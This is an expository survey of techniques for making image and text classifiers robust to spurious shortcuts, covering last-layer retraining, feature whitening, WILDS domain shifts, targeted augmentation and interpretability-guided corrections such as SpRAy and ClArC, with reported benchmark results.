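In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested how much group labels contribute to last-layer retraining. They fitted the last layer to held-out data balanced only by class. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy of deep feature reweighting, compared with 76% when they did not balance the data.

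Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) compares the final network with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out examples on which the two disagree most. The groups on which the model performs worst make up a larger share of these examples than of the full held-out set. The developer needs class labels only for the selected examples, which are less than 3% of the held-out set. SELF still uses a small set of group labels for tuning.

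| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Chosen by disagreement (SELF) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The CivilComments scores are higher than those above because LaBonte and colleagues merge all the identity groups into one. Waterbirds is a weak test of doing without group labels, because the backgrounds in its validation set are already balanced. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set, balancing by class leaves a gap of 13 points.

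LaBonte and colleagues also reported what they called a free lunch. They trained a network on 95% of the training data and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, balancing by class both times. Both portions had the same imbalance between groups, yet worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than when they trained on all the data at once, and they could not explain why.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why the method works. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training and held-out data. Retraining the last layer clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Without any class balancing, it gave no clear gain on any of the four benchmarks. Their measurements didn't support their initial hypothesis, that networks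 squeeze the training examples of each class together in a way that hides the minority groups, and that fresh data undo this.

They attribute the free lunch to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling the rarer class more often, which harms the training of a whole network on CelebA and CivilComments but does little harm when only the last layer is trained. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis by one of the same researchers, also reports that this kind of balancing often makes worst-group accuracy collapse.

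The same account covers automatic feature reweighting, which *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) introduced. This method weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave the correct class and γ is a setting, and adjusts for class size. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 34 times the weight of one from the same class with p = 0.9. In one case, the four groups got 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is fairly close to equal. So, like Just Train Twice, the method balances the groups without anyone labelling them. Hill and colleagues point out that researchers still lack a good theory of why networks learn core features alongside shortcuts, or of how better balance shifts the weights between them.

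### Whitening the features

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) changes the features instead of the data. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's features, so a retrained last layer is one example. The usual penalty on a probe is τ times the sum of its squared weights, where τ sets the strength. This penalty favours features that vary a lot. If the network in the toy case stores the shortcut as 5s instead of s, a weight of 0.4 contributes 2s to the score and adds 0.16τ to the penalty. If it stores the shortcut as s, the same contribution needs a weight of 2, which adds 4τ.

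With many correlated features, the same argument applies to directions in the activations. Holstege and colleagues show that the penalty equals

τ × Σ v_k² / λ_k

where λ_k is the variance of the activations along direction k, and v_k measures how much the probe relies on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The larger the variance, the cheaper the direction is to use. Whitening removes this preference by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Rescaling each feature separately, as in deep feature reweighting, leaves the correlations between features in place, and some directions still vary far more than others.

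On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised a probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with leaving them untransformed, and by 23.6 points compared with rescaling each feature separately. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Adding it to deep feature reweighting or automatic feature reweighting improved their Waterbirds scores but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

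Whitening is easy to try because it requires no group labels or knowledge of the shortcut. But it helps only if the shortcut lies along high-variance directions. If the core feature lies along those directions, whitening removes an advantage the developer would want to keep. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the negation words in MultiNLI may not be a simple, high-variance feature, and that a model may need them to judge some sentences correctly.

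### Using internals without reading them

Last-layer retraining depends on the structure of a network's internals, because it works only if some weighting of the final features separates the bird from the background. The regression finds suitable weights from a few hundred images, and people label the background of each image. The method would work just as well if every feature were unintelligible on its own, as long as a weighted sum of the features recovered the bird.

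On these benchmarks, labelled examples were enough to remove a shortcut from inside a network without understanding how the network represented it. This weakens one argument for making a model's internals legible. The results are still somewhat encouraging for people who want to read networks, because core features and shortcuts are often separate enough for a linear classifier to tell apart. Le and colleagues also show that reading a network after the correction can help check what the new classifier relies on, although they did not use what they found to build a better one.

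In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to automate the search for the shortcut as well. Their method takes held-out examples that a network assigns to the same class, some of them wrongly, and learns a small set of directions in the activations that is enough to produce that prediction. It then retrains the last layer so that activity along those directions no longer leads to the correct label. They present this as a way to avoid the domain knowledge and interpretation normally needed to identify a shortcut.

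With no group labels, even for tuning, the method scored 83.4% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 72.2% for last-layer retraining with class labels only. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays grouped by diagnosis, race and sex, the corresponding scores were 75.0% and 72.7%, and ordinary training scored 22.0%. Retraining against randomly chosen directions also helped on CheXpert, though less, so at least part of the gain doesn't depend on having found a real shortcut. A developer also can't tell from the scores whether the learned directions correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise as a shortcut.

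## Data augmentation and natural shifts: the WILDS benchmark

Waterbirds has a deliberately built shortcut, so anyone using the benchmark knows what will change between training and testing. Developers deploying a model often don't know what will change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the change came from real use, such as a move to a new hospital, camera, country or set of users.

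Some of these datasets resemble Waterbirds, because the training and test examples come from the same groups and only the groups' proportions can differ. Others require domain generalisation, where the test examples come from a domain, such as a hospital, that supplied no training data. Group DRO's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because a new hospital may not resemble any mixture of the training hospitals.

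### A tumour detector at a fifth hospital

Camelyon17 consists of 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches 96 pixels wide, and the classifier predicts whether the centre of each patch contains any tumour. Half of the centres do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last column shows the results of ordinary training.

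| Use | Source | Patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospitals | 302,436 | – |
| Validation | The same three hospitals | 33,560 | 93.2% |
| Validation | A fourth hospital | 34,904 | 84.9% |
| Test | A fifth hospital | 85,054 | 70.3% |

Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most different. To check whether its slides were just harder to classify, they moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that accuracy had dropped largely because the training set had no slides from that hospital.

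The main difference between the hospitals is probably stain colour. Laboratories dye tissue to make the cells visible, and the colours vary between laboratories. Colour can give a classifier a shortcut even though recognising the hospital doesn't reveal the label, since every hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, plotted the colours of tumour and normal patches separately for each training hospital and found that the two types differed in average colour. A classifier can therefore do well in training by applying a cut-off to the colour, but the same cut-off would misclassify many patches at a hospital with differently tinted slides.

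### Backgrounds that are partly useful

In another WILDS dataset, iWildCam, a classifier identifies animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras. It trains on pictures from 243 cameras and is tested on 48 others. The cameras don't move, so each camera's pictures have nearly the same background, and a classifier can learn to associate a particular arrangement of trees with the species photographed there.

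But the background also shows the habitat, which is real evidence about the species. African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests, for example, and many of the animals are too blurred, dark or hidden to identify by appearance alone. A developer can treat the whole background as a shortcut on Waterbirds, but doing so here would discard information that still helps at new cameras.

The score for iWildCam is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of its photographs that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions for that species that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Models trained in the ordinary way scored 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new cameras.

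### Ordinary training against its rivals

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO, using the domains (hospitals or cameras) as the groups, and with two methods meant to make a network's features behave the same way in every domain. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the final features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best last layer differs between domains.

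| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy at the fifth hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 at new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Group DRO gained 14 points on CivilComments, where the test comments mention the same identity groups as the training comments. CORAL and IRM also did well there, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation of both methods, which sampled the minority group more often. On the datasets with new domains, the three methods mostly did no better than ordinary training and sometimes did much worse.

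Camelyon17 also shows how hard it is to choose a method in advance. All three alternatives scored slightly higher than ordinary training at the fourth hospital (85.5% to 86.2%, against 84.9%) but lower at the fifth. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied between ordinary training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some of the resulting networks did well there, but the training and validation data gave no reliable way to identify them.

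Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already raised doubts about such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). On seven image datasets, they compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including Group DRO, CORAL and IRM. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the state of the art on every dataset. On PACS, which contains images in four styles, such as photographs and cartoons, its accuracy on the style left out of training averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result they cite.

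Part of that margin probably comes from their use of a ResNet-50, since most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18. Their version of ordinary training also included random crops, flips and colour changes on all but the simplest datasets. The comparison therefore shows that several elaborate training objectives added little to a good network with standard augmentation, not that developers can ignore shifts between domains.

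Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because the developer has no data from the new domain to tune on. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)*, a collection of published scores, shows how much this choice matters. It lists ordinary training at 70.3% in one set of experiments and at 90.2% in another that tuned it differently. IRM is also listed at 90.2%, and Just Train Twice at 69.1%, just below the lower score for ordinary training.

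### How augmentation removes a shortcut

Reweighting and subsampling need training examples that contradict the shortcut, while augmentation creates them. The developer takes a training example, changes the shortcut feature at random, keeps the label, and trains on the result. If the new value is independent of the label, the feature no longer helps predict the label.

Partly changing the feature can be enough. Suppose tumour patches average +1 on some colour scale and normal patches average −1, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cut-off at zero then classifies 97.7% of patches correctly. If the developer shifts each patch's colour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, the same cut-off classifies only about 63% correctly. The shift doesn't change the shape of the cells, so shape becomes a better predictor than colour.

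The difficulty is deciding what to change. Gao and colleagues sort features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help to predict the label in new ones. For iWildCam, this gives:

| | Helps at new cameras | Doesn't help at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Similar at every camera | The animal's appearance | Which way the animal faces |
| Varies between cameras | Habitat | Incidental background details |

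Generic augmentation, such as flipping images, changes features like the direction the animal faces but doesn't change the shortcut. Domain-invariant augmentation tries to randomise everything that varies between cameras, including the habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises only the incidental differences between cameras.

Gao and colleagues analyse these options in a linear regression model. Each domain has p attributes that vary from one domain to the next. Only a few of them affect the label, and the model trains on D domains with unlimited examples from each. Let K be the extra error, at new domains, of a model that ignores all of these attributes. Compared with the best possible linear model, the expected extra error is then:

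- at least K × (1 − D/p) with no augmentation or generic augmentation, when D is smaller than p;
- exactly K with domain-invariant augmentation, regardless of how many domains there are;
- at most on the order of K × (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough relative to the number of useful attributes.

The simulations use 5 useful attributes and 500 useless ones, which vary ten times as much between domains as within them. With 200 training domains, the formulas give an extra error of at least 0.60K without augmentation and at most about 0.06K with targeted augmentation.

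The shortcut arises here because the training data cover too few domains. If only one training camera stands in a savanna, and a crooked tree appears in all its pictures, a model can use the tree as a sign of savanna. More cameras will correct this, but more photographs from the same camera won't. Camelyon17 also has few training domains, with only three hospitals.

### Stain colours and pasted animals

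For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues used stain colour jitter, a technique that pathology researchers had developed earlier. It works in three steps:

1. Convert the colour of each pixel into amounts of the individual stains, using a fixed table of the colours that each stain produces.
2. Multiply the amounts by a random number close to 1 and add a small random number.
3. Convert the result back into an ordinary colour image and keep the original label.

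Accuracy at the fifth hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods tested, which included generic augmentation and several invariance methods.

For iWildCam, the researchers cut each animal out of its photograph and pasted it onto an empty photograph from the training set. To preserve the habitat, they used only empty photographs from cameras that had also recorded that species. For BirdCalls, a dataset they compiled from sound recordings, they pasted bird calls onto background noise from the same region and imitated changes in microphone settings. As a control, they repeated both experiments without restricting where the backgrounds came from. The scores are macro F1 on data from cameras or microphones that supplied no training data.

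| Training data | iWildCam | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Pasted onto any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Pasted onto a background from a suitable habitat | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Pasting onto any background helped, and preserving the habitat helped further. The two augmented versions differ mainly in whether the background still fits the species, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of habitat. On iWildCam, matching backgrounds by country (36.7) worked about as well as the same-species rule, which supports the idea that the rule works by preserving habitat.

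These augmentations require human knowledge of the data, but nobody has to examine a trained network. Someone has to know that laboratories stain tissue differently, that a change of tint doesn't turn normal tissue into a tumour, and that habitat limits which animals can appear. Pasting also requires an outline of each animal, which existing detection software supplied. The colour plots that explain the Camelyon17 shortcut are plots of the images themselves, so a developer could have made them before training anything.

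*ContriMix* automates part of this for stain colour. It learns to separate the content of a pathology image from its colour, and creates new training images by combining content and colour from different images. It needs no record of which hospital an image came from, but its designers still had to choose to vary stain colour.

Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* gives an idea of later results. Its top scores, from July 2024, are 95.4% for a self-supervised vision transformer, 94.6% for ContriMix and 92.1% for ordinary training with targeted augmentation. LISA, which blends images of the same class from different hospitals, scored 77.1%. Scores from different years are for the same test, because the 2.0 update of WILDS added unlabelled data without changing the labelled data or the metrics.

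But these results don't all come from comparable methods. Koh and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for entries that use colour augmentation or pretrained networks. Pretraining can make a very large difference. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and their captions, it scored 96.0% at the fifth hospital without stain augmentation and 97.1% with it. So most of the original drop can disappear without anyone identifying the shortcut. On iWildCam, fine-tuned CLIP scored 43.5 without pasting and 45.5 with it, still about ten points below its scores at the training cameras.

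### Generated backgrounds and generated birds

Image generators can now create counterexamples that were never photographed. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) applies this to Waterbirds. Detection software outlines the bird, and an image generator paints four new backgrounds around it from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". In a self-supervised stage, the network first trains on pairs of these pictures without labels. It learns to give similar activations to the same bird in front of different backgrounds and dissimilar activations to different birds. It then trains on the labels, with equally weighted groups for two passes and with Group DRO after that.

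The full system reached 92.5% accuracy on the worst group. Without the self-supervised stage it reached 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for Group DRO without generated images. Adding the images as extra training data apparently did not help, and the gain depended on training the network with information about which pictures showed the same bird. The full system scored only 0.2 points higher than the figure they list for deep feature reweighting, which needs no image generator. The gap was larger on MetaShift, where cats and dogs appear with different household and outdoor objects, with the system at 81.7% and deep feature reweighting at 72.8%.

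*DDB* (diffusion-driven balancing) keeps the background and replaces the bird. It selects training images on which an ordinary classifier has low loss, since these usually come from the majority groups. It then has an image generator repaint the bird as one of the other class, so a waterbird on water becomes a landbird on water. It uses 20 to 40 example images per class to teach the generator what each class looks like.

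Some of the repainted birds come out badly, so the method discards images that fail either of two automatic checks. First, the ordinary classifier's probability for the old class must fall below that class's average. Second, the repainted region must contribute enough to the classifier's score for the new class. *DDB* measures this contribution with integrated gradients, an attribution method that gradually changes the original image into the edited one and adds up each pixel's effect on the score. On Waterbirds, the checks removed 924 of 2,412 generated images. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% with the checks and 91.3% without them.

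This is a mixed case. The correction uses an explanation tool, but nobody reads the explanation, and the tool serves to detect bad pictures rather than to find out what the classifier relies on. The experiment removes both checks together, so the share of the 1.7 points due to attribution is unknown and may be small. Integrated gradients over a whole image add up to the change in the classifier's score, and unchanged pixels contribute nothing. If the generator altered only the bird, a developer could get the same number by subtracting one score from the other. The attribution adds something only when the generator has also disturbed the rest of the picture.

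The 93.0% may also be too high. It came from using 30 example images per class, while using 10, 20 or 40 gave between 89.9% and 90.5%. Yadav and colleagues list the same method at 88.4%.

| Method | What the generator changes | Group labels | Worst Waterbirds group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Background | Training and validation | 92.5% |
| The same, without self-supervision | Background | Training and validation | 89.6% |
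| *DDB* | Bird | Validation | 93.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Whole image | None | 89.5% |

These scores are close to those of Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, so the main attraction of generated images on Waterbirds is that they can reduce the need for group labels. The approach of Luo and colleagues is the clearest example. Separating a bird from its surroundings is also unusually easy in Waterbirds because the birds are pasted in, whereas a generator can't isolate stain colour by outlining it.

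### Reading a better score at a new site

In Waterbirds, higher accuracy on images of waterbirds on land is fairly direct evidence that a classifier relies less on the background. Higher accuracy at Camelyon17's fifth hospital is harder to interpret, because hospitals differ in more than their stains. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had later-stage cancer, and the stage affects how tumours look. CLIP's 96.0% accuracy could reflect less reliance on colour, better recognition of cells, or both.

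Stain colour jitter provides better evidence about the cause because it alters only colour. But augmentation can also help by discouraging a network from memorising its training images, and some generic augmentations improved accuracy at the fifth hospital too. The pasting experiments are more convincing because their control differs in only one respect.

A model can also do better at new sites because it is better everywhere. Across many models, scores on new cameras rise in a straight line with scores on iWildCam's training cameras. Gao and colleagues found that generic augmentation moved models along this line, whereas pasting animals onto suitable backgrounds raised their scores on new cameras above it. A score above the line suggests that the model relies less on peculiarities of the training cameras, but we can't tell from the score which ones.

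A poor score at a new site also doesn't prove that a shortcut is to blame. Koh and colleagues examined records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, using models to predict whether each person had one. Accuracy varied widely between racial groups and locations. Training models specifically on the groups or places with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, and the researchers suspect that the records for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. They left this dataset out of WILDS, which includes only shifts that cause a large drop in performance. The benchmark therefore can't show how often moving a model to a new site lowers its performance.

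## How explanations are turned into corrections

Poor accuracy at a new hospital can show that a model has a problem, but not which feature caused the errors. Explanation methods are meant to identify that feature, and interpretability-guided fixes use this information to change the model. The main fixes for image classifiers differ in what they show a person and in how much the later steps depend on that person's answer.

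### Heatmaps and their clusters

Layer-wise relevance propagation explains a single prediction by dividing the model's output among the pixels of the image. It starts with the score for the predicted class and works backwards through the layers. Let z_ij be what neuron i contributed to neuron j in the next layer (its activation times the connecting weight). If neuron j holds relevance R_j, then neuron i receives

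R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

For example, a neuron with a relevance of 8 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original output. The rule guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the individual shares are right. Researchers use several versions of the rule that divide relevance differently.

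*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used these heatmaps to discover the copyright tag on horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a popular dataset carried the tag, and nobody had noticed. For one classifier, the heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner, where the tag was. A person had to recognise the tag and know that it isn't part of a horse. The researchers then confirmed the suspicion without heatmaps by pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

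Each heatmap covers only one image, and many images don't contain the shortcut, so a person might look through hundreds and miss it. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) reduces this work:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, and usually shrink it.
2. Measure how similar the heatmaps are, and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes these links to represent each heatmap by a few numbers. Heatmaps with many links between them end up close together.
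4. Cluster these representations, or plot them in two dimensions.
5. Have a person look at each cluster, work out what its images have in common, and decide whether the model should be using it.

ExMap, which clusters heatmaps to replace group labels, leaves out the last step.

SpRAy grouped the heatmaps for the horse pictures into four clusters. The heatmaps focused on the horse and rider in one cluster, on the tag in two (one for upright pictures and one for wide ones), and on hurdles and other riding equipment in the fourth. The tag is clearly a shortcut, but hurdles are less clear-cut because they are real evidence that a horse is nearby. Clustering can't settle whether a feature is a shortcut. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that this judgment often depends on expert knowledge and on how someone expects the model to behave.

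SpRAy also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. A deep network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue because the edges show sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

The final step also lets a person label many images at once, which supplies the group labels that other corrections need. But Delzer and Bender found this difficult with 1,000 images per dataset and only ten in each minority group. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew boundaries around clusters on the plots by hand. Even then, the labels were consistently accurate only for a simple artificial dataset of coloured squares. In a set of faces where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark, SpRAy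 labelled 30 unsmiling faces as having a strong watermark, but only six did. The researchers knew which shortcut they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

Some of these failures could be useful to a developer. SpRAy grouped the lymph-node images from Camelyon17 by whether a black bar covered part of the tissue, rather than by the hospital's stain colour. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it may well have been a second shortcut. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar and didn't pursue it.

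### Finding a direction for the shortcut

Once someone labels which images contain the shortcut, the next step is to locate it in the network's activations. A concept activation vector is a direction in one layer's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "has a watermark". The original method trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction.

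The weights that best separate two sets of images can differ from the direction that leads from one set to the other. Suppose neuron 1 computes s + e and neuron 2 computes e, where s is the shortcut and e is unrelated variation. The best way to detect s is to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, which gives the direction (1, −1). But adding the shortcut to an image changes only neuron 1, so a correction should target the direction (1, 0).

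The covariance calculation that P-ClArC can use avoids this problem. With a yes-or-no label, it gives the average activation of images with the shortcut minus the average activation of images without it. In the example, this difference is along (1, 0) as long as e is equally common in both sets. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) tested both approaches by adding a known shortcut to images and recording how the activations changed. In a VGG-16 network, the covariance method's directions had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, while the similarity was below 0.6 for directions from linear classifiers and similar regressions.

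Both averages should come from images of a single class. On Waterbirds, comparing all the images with water backgrounds to all those with land backgrounds would mostly compare waterbirds with landbirds, so the resulting direction would capture the type of bird as well as the background.

Finding a direction therefore means computing two averages and subtracting one from the other, and a person has to interpret something only if the labels are missing. Either way, the labels come before the direction. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders on text classifiers reverse this order. The autoencoder first splits the network's activations into many features, and a person or another model then selects which ones to switch off.

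### Removing the direction

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of corrections that use such a direction. Anders and colleagues introduced the projective version, P-ClArC, which inserts an extra layer into the trained network. If a is an image's activations, v is the shortcut direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut, the new layer computes

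a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

The first term removes the activations' component along v, and the second replaces it with the average for clean images. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and an image's activations are (5, 10). Their component along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If the average for clean images is 1, the layer subtracts 10v and returns (−1, 2), whose component along v is 1. Every image now has the same component along v, so later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart.

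If only one class contains the shortcut, the corrected network may need no further training. Otherwise, the developer can retrain the layers after the projection but has to freeze the earlier ones, since they could learn to represent the shortcut in a new direction.

The projection weakens core features whose direction overlaps with v. If the core feature lies along (1, 0) in the example, its overlap with v is 0.6, and the projection reduces its strength to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of the original. With an overlap of 0.9, its strength falls to 0.44 of the original. The projection also applies to every image and every class, whether or not the shortcut is present.

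Right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, leaves the activations alone and changes how the later layers use them. It continues training with the loss

L = L_class + λ × (∇ₐf(a) · v)²

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, f(a) is the model's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₐf(a) measures how the output responds to small changes in each activation, so its product with v measures how much the output changes when the shortcut gets slightly stronger. For the toy network that computed c + 2s from a core feature c and a shortcut s, the gradient is (1, 2). If v is (0, 1), the penalty is 4λ. A network that computes 2c pays nothing.

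If v is wrong, this penalty can favor a worse score. If v were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the penalty would be 1.44λ for the ideal score 2c but zero for 4c − 3s, which treats water as evidence against a waterbird. Unlike projection, RR-ClArC can still keep some of a core feature that overlaps with v if using it lowers the classification loss by more than the penalty.

Dreyer and colleagues compared these methods on networks with planted shortcuts. In hand X-rays, the shortcut was extra brightness in one age group. In skin images, it was a barely visible message hidden in the lowest digits of the pixel values. The planted shortcut was absent from all "clean" test images and present in all "shortcut" test images. The augmentative version in the table adds the direction to every image's activations during further training.

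| Method | Hand X-rays, clean | Hand X-rays, shortcut | Skin images, clean | Skin images, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8% | 49.8% | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| Projective ClArC | 78.9% | 77.4% | 19.7% | 29.6% |
| Augmentative ClArC | 77.8% | 69.0% | 77.7% | 72.8% |
| Right-reason ClArC | 78.8% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 75.6% |

Projection worked very well for the VGG-16 trained on X-rays but ruined the EfficientNet-B0 trained on skin images. RR-ClArC was more reliable, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points on the skin images and by 4.6 points in an EfficientNet-B0 that classified hair colour.

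A shortcut for one class can be a core feature for another. Dreyer and colleagues planted a timestamp in pictures of the tench, a kind of fish, and then corrected the network. The projective and augmentative versions of ClArC lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", which depend on similar features. RR-ClArC can apply its penalty to the tench output alone, which preserved accuracy on those classes. Someone still has to know that numbers are legitimate evidence for a clock and irrelevant to a fish, because neither the direction nor the formula contains that information.

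### Asking whether the class has changed

Heatmaps show which regions of an image a model relies on, but not always which features in those regions it uses. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from microscope images of rat ovarian follicles. Pathologists distinguish "growing" follicles from "primordial" ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, but size doesn't define the class. Heatmaps suggested that a detection network wasn't using the cell layers as expected, but they didn't show what it was using.

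The researchers then generated counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the software enlarged it without adding cells, so the classifier evidently relied on size. The counterfactuals came from a second classifier trained on masked images, so the two kinds of explanation can't be strictly compared. But size is plausibly hard to show in a heatmap, because every part of a large follicle contributes to its size.

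Counterfactual knowledge distillation turns these pictures into a correction:

1. Take a training image and choose a class other than its own.
2. Use a generative model to alter the image until the classifier predicts the chosen class. Changing pixels directly would often produce noise that fools the classifier but looks like nothing to a person.
3. Show the original and the altered image to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
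4. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training set with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

The 2023 version also adds the images whose class has changed, labelled with their new class. Delzer and Bender discard these images because they usually fall into groups that are already large. For the follicle images, a person judged 100 counterfactuals in each of three rounds by pressing one of two buttons. After these rounds, the counterfactuals that turned a growing follicle into a primordial one removed cells instead of shrinking the follicle.

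This procedure can work even when a minority group is empty. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, group DRO and subsampling have no counterexamples to emphasise, and ClArC can't compare images of one class with and without the shortcut. But if the classifier relies on the background, the easiest way to change its prediction for a waterbird on water is to replace the water with land. The teacher still labels the edited image a waterbird, and this label gives the training set its first example of a waterbird on land.

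The generative model also has to produce a combination that is absent from its training data. Bender and colleagues tested this on celebrity faces, where blond hair was perfectly correlated with a copyright tag, a change in brightness or a change in colour. They trained the generative model on the same biased pictures as the classifiers, which did no better than chance on unbiased pictures before correction. Distillation improved accuracy substantially for all three shortcuts. However, a generative model can fairly easily change brightness without altering the hair. Separating more closely connected features would be a harder test.

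Choosing when to stop is hard without unbiased validation data, so the method tracks the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. In the brightness experiment, this share rose with accuracy on unbiased images, while ordinary validation accuracy fell.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) compared several teachers on the coloured squares. A person, an unbiased model and a program given the location of the core feature all improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the benefit comes from the information the teacher provides and not from having more images. But random answers also put wrong labels into the training set, which would harm the classifier anyway. The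 researchers' test of ordinary augmentation with the same kind of generative model is a better control. It left average group accuracy unchanged on three of five datasets.

The quality of the counterfactuals matters as much as the teacher. With 1,000 Camelyon17 images, the researchers' own generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three older generators left it unchanged or lowered it. Their generator follows a smoothed copy of the classifier, tries to change one feature at a time, and avoids changing the same feature in different versions of an image.

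Distillation ends up as data augmentation because it produces a larger set of labelled images, as Gao and colleagues did by pasting animals onto new backgrounds. In distillation, however, the classifier's responses determine what to vary. The teacher only has to recognise a growing follicle, as anyone labelling the original data must, and doesn't have to name the shortcut or understand the network.

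### A vision-language model as the reader

Judging explanations one image at a time takes up a lot of an expert's time. In 2026, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, gave most of this work to GPT-4o, a general model that accepts both images and text. An expert writes a short description of each class, and the rest runs automatically:

1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since an easy shortcut tends to make it confident.
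2. Compute a heatmap for each one and divide the areas that support the prediction into a few regions.
3. Give GPT-4o the image, the regions, the correct label and the expert's description, and ask whether each region is relevant to the class.
4. Have a second model call turn each written assessment into a yes or no.
5. Retrain the classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to pixels in the irrelevant regions.

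The penalty is an older idea called "right for the right reasons". It resembles the penalty in RR-ClArC, but it applies to marked pixels instead of a direction in the activations.

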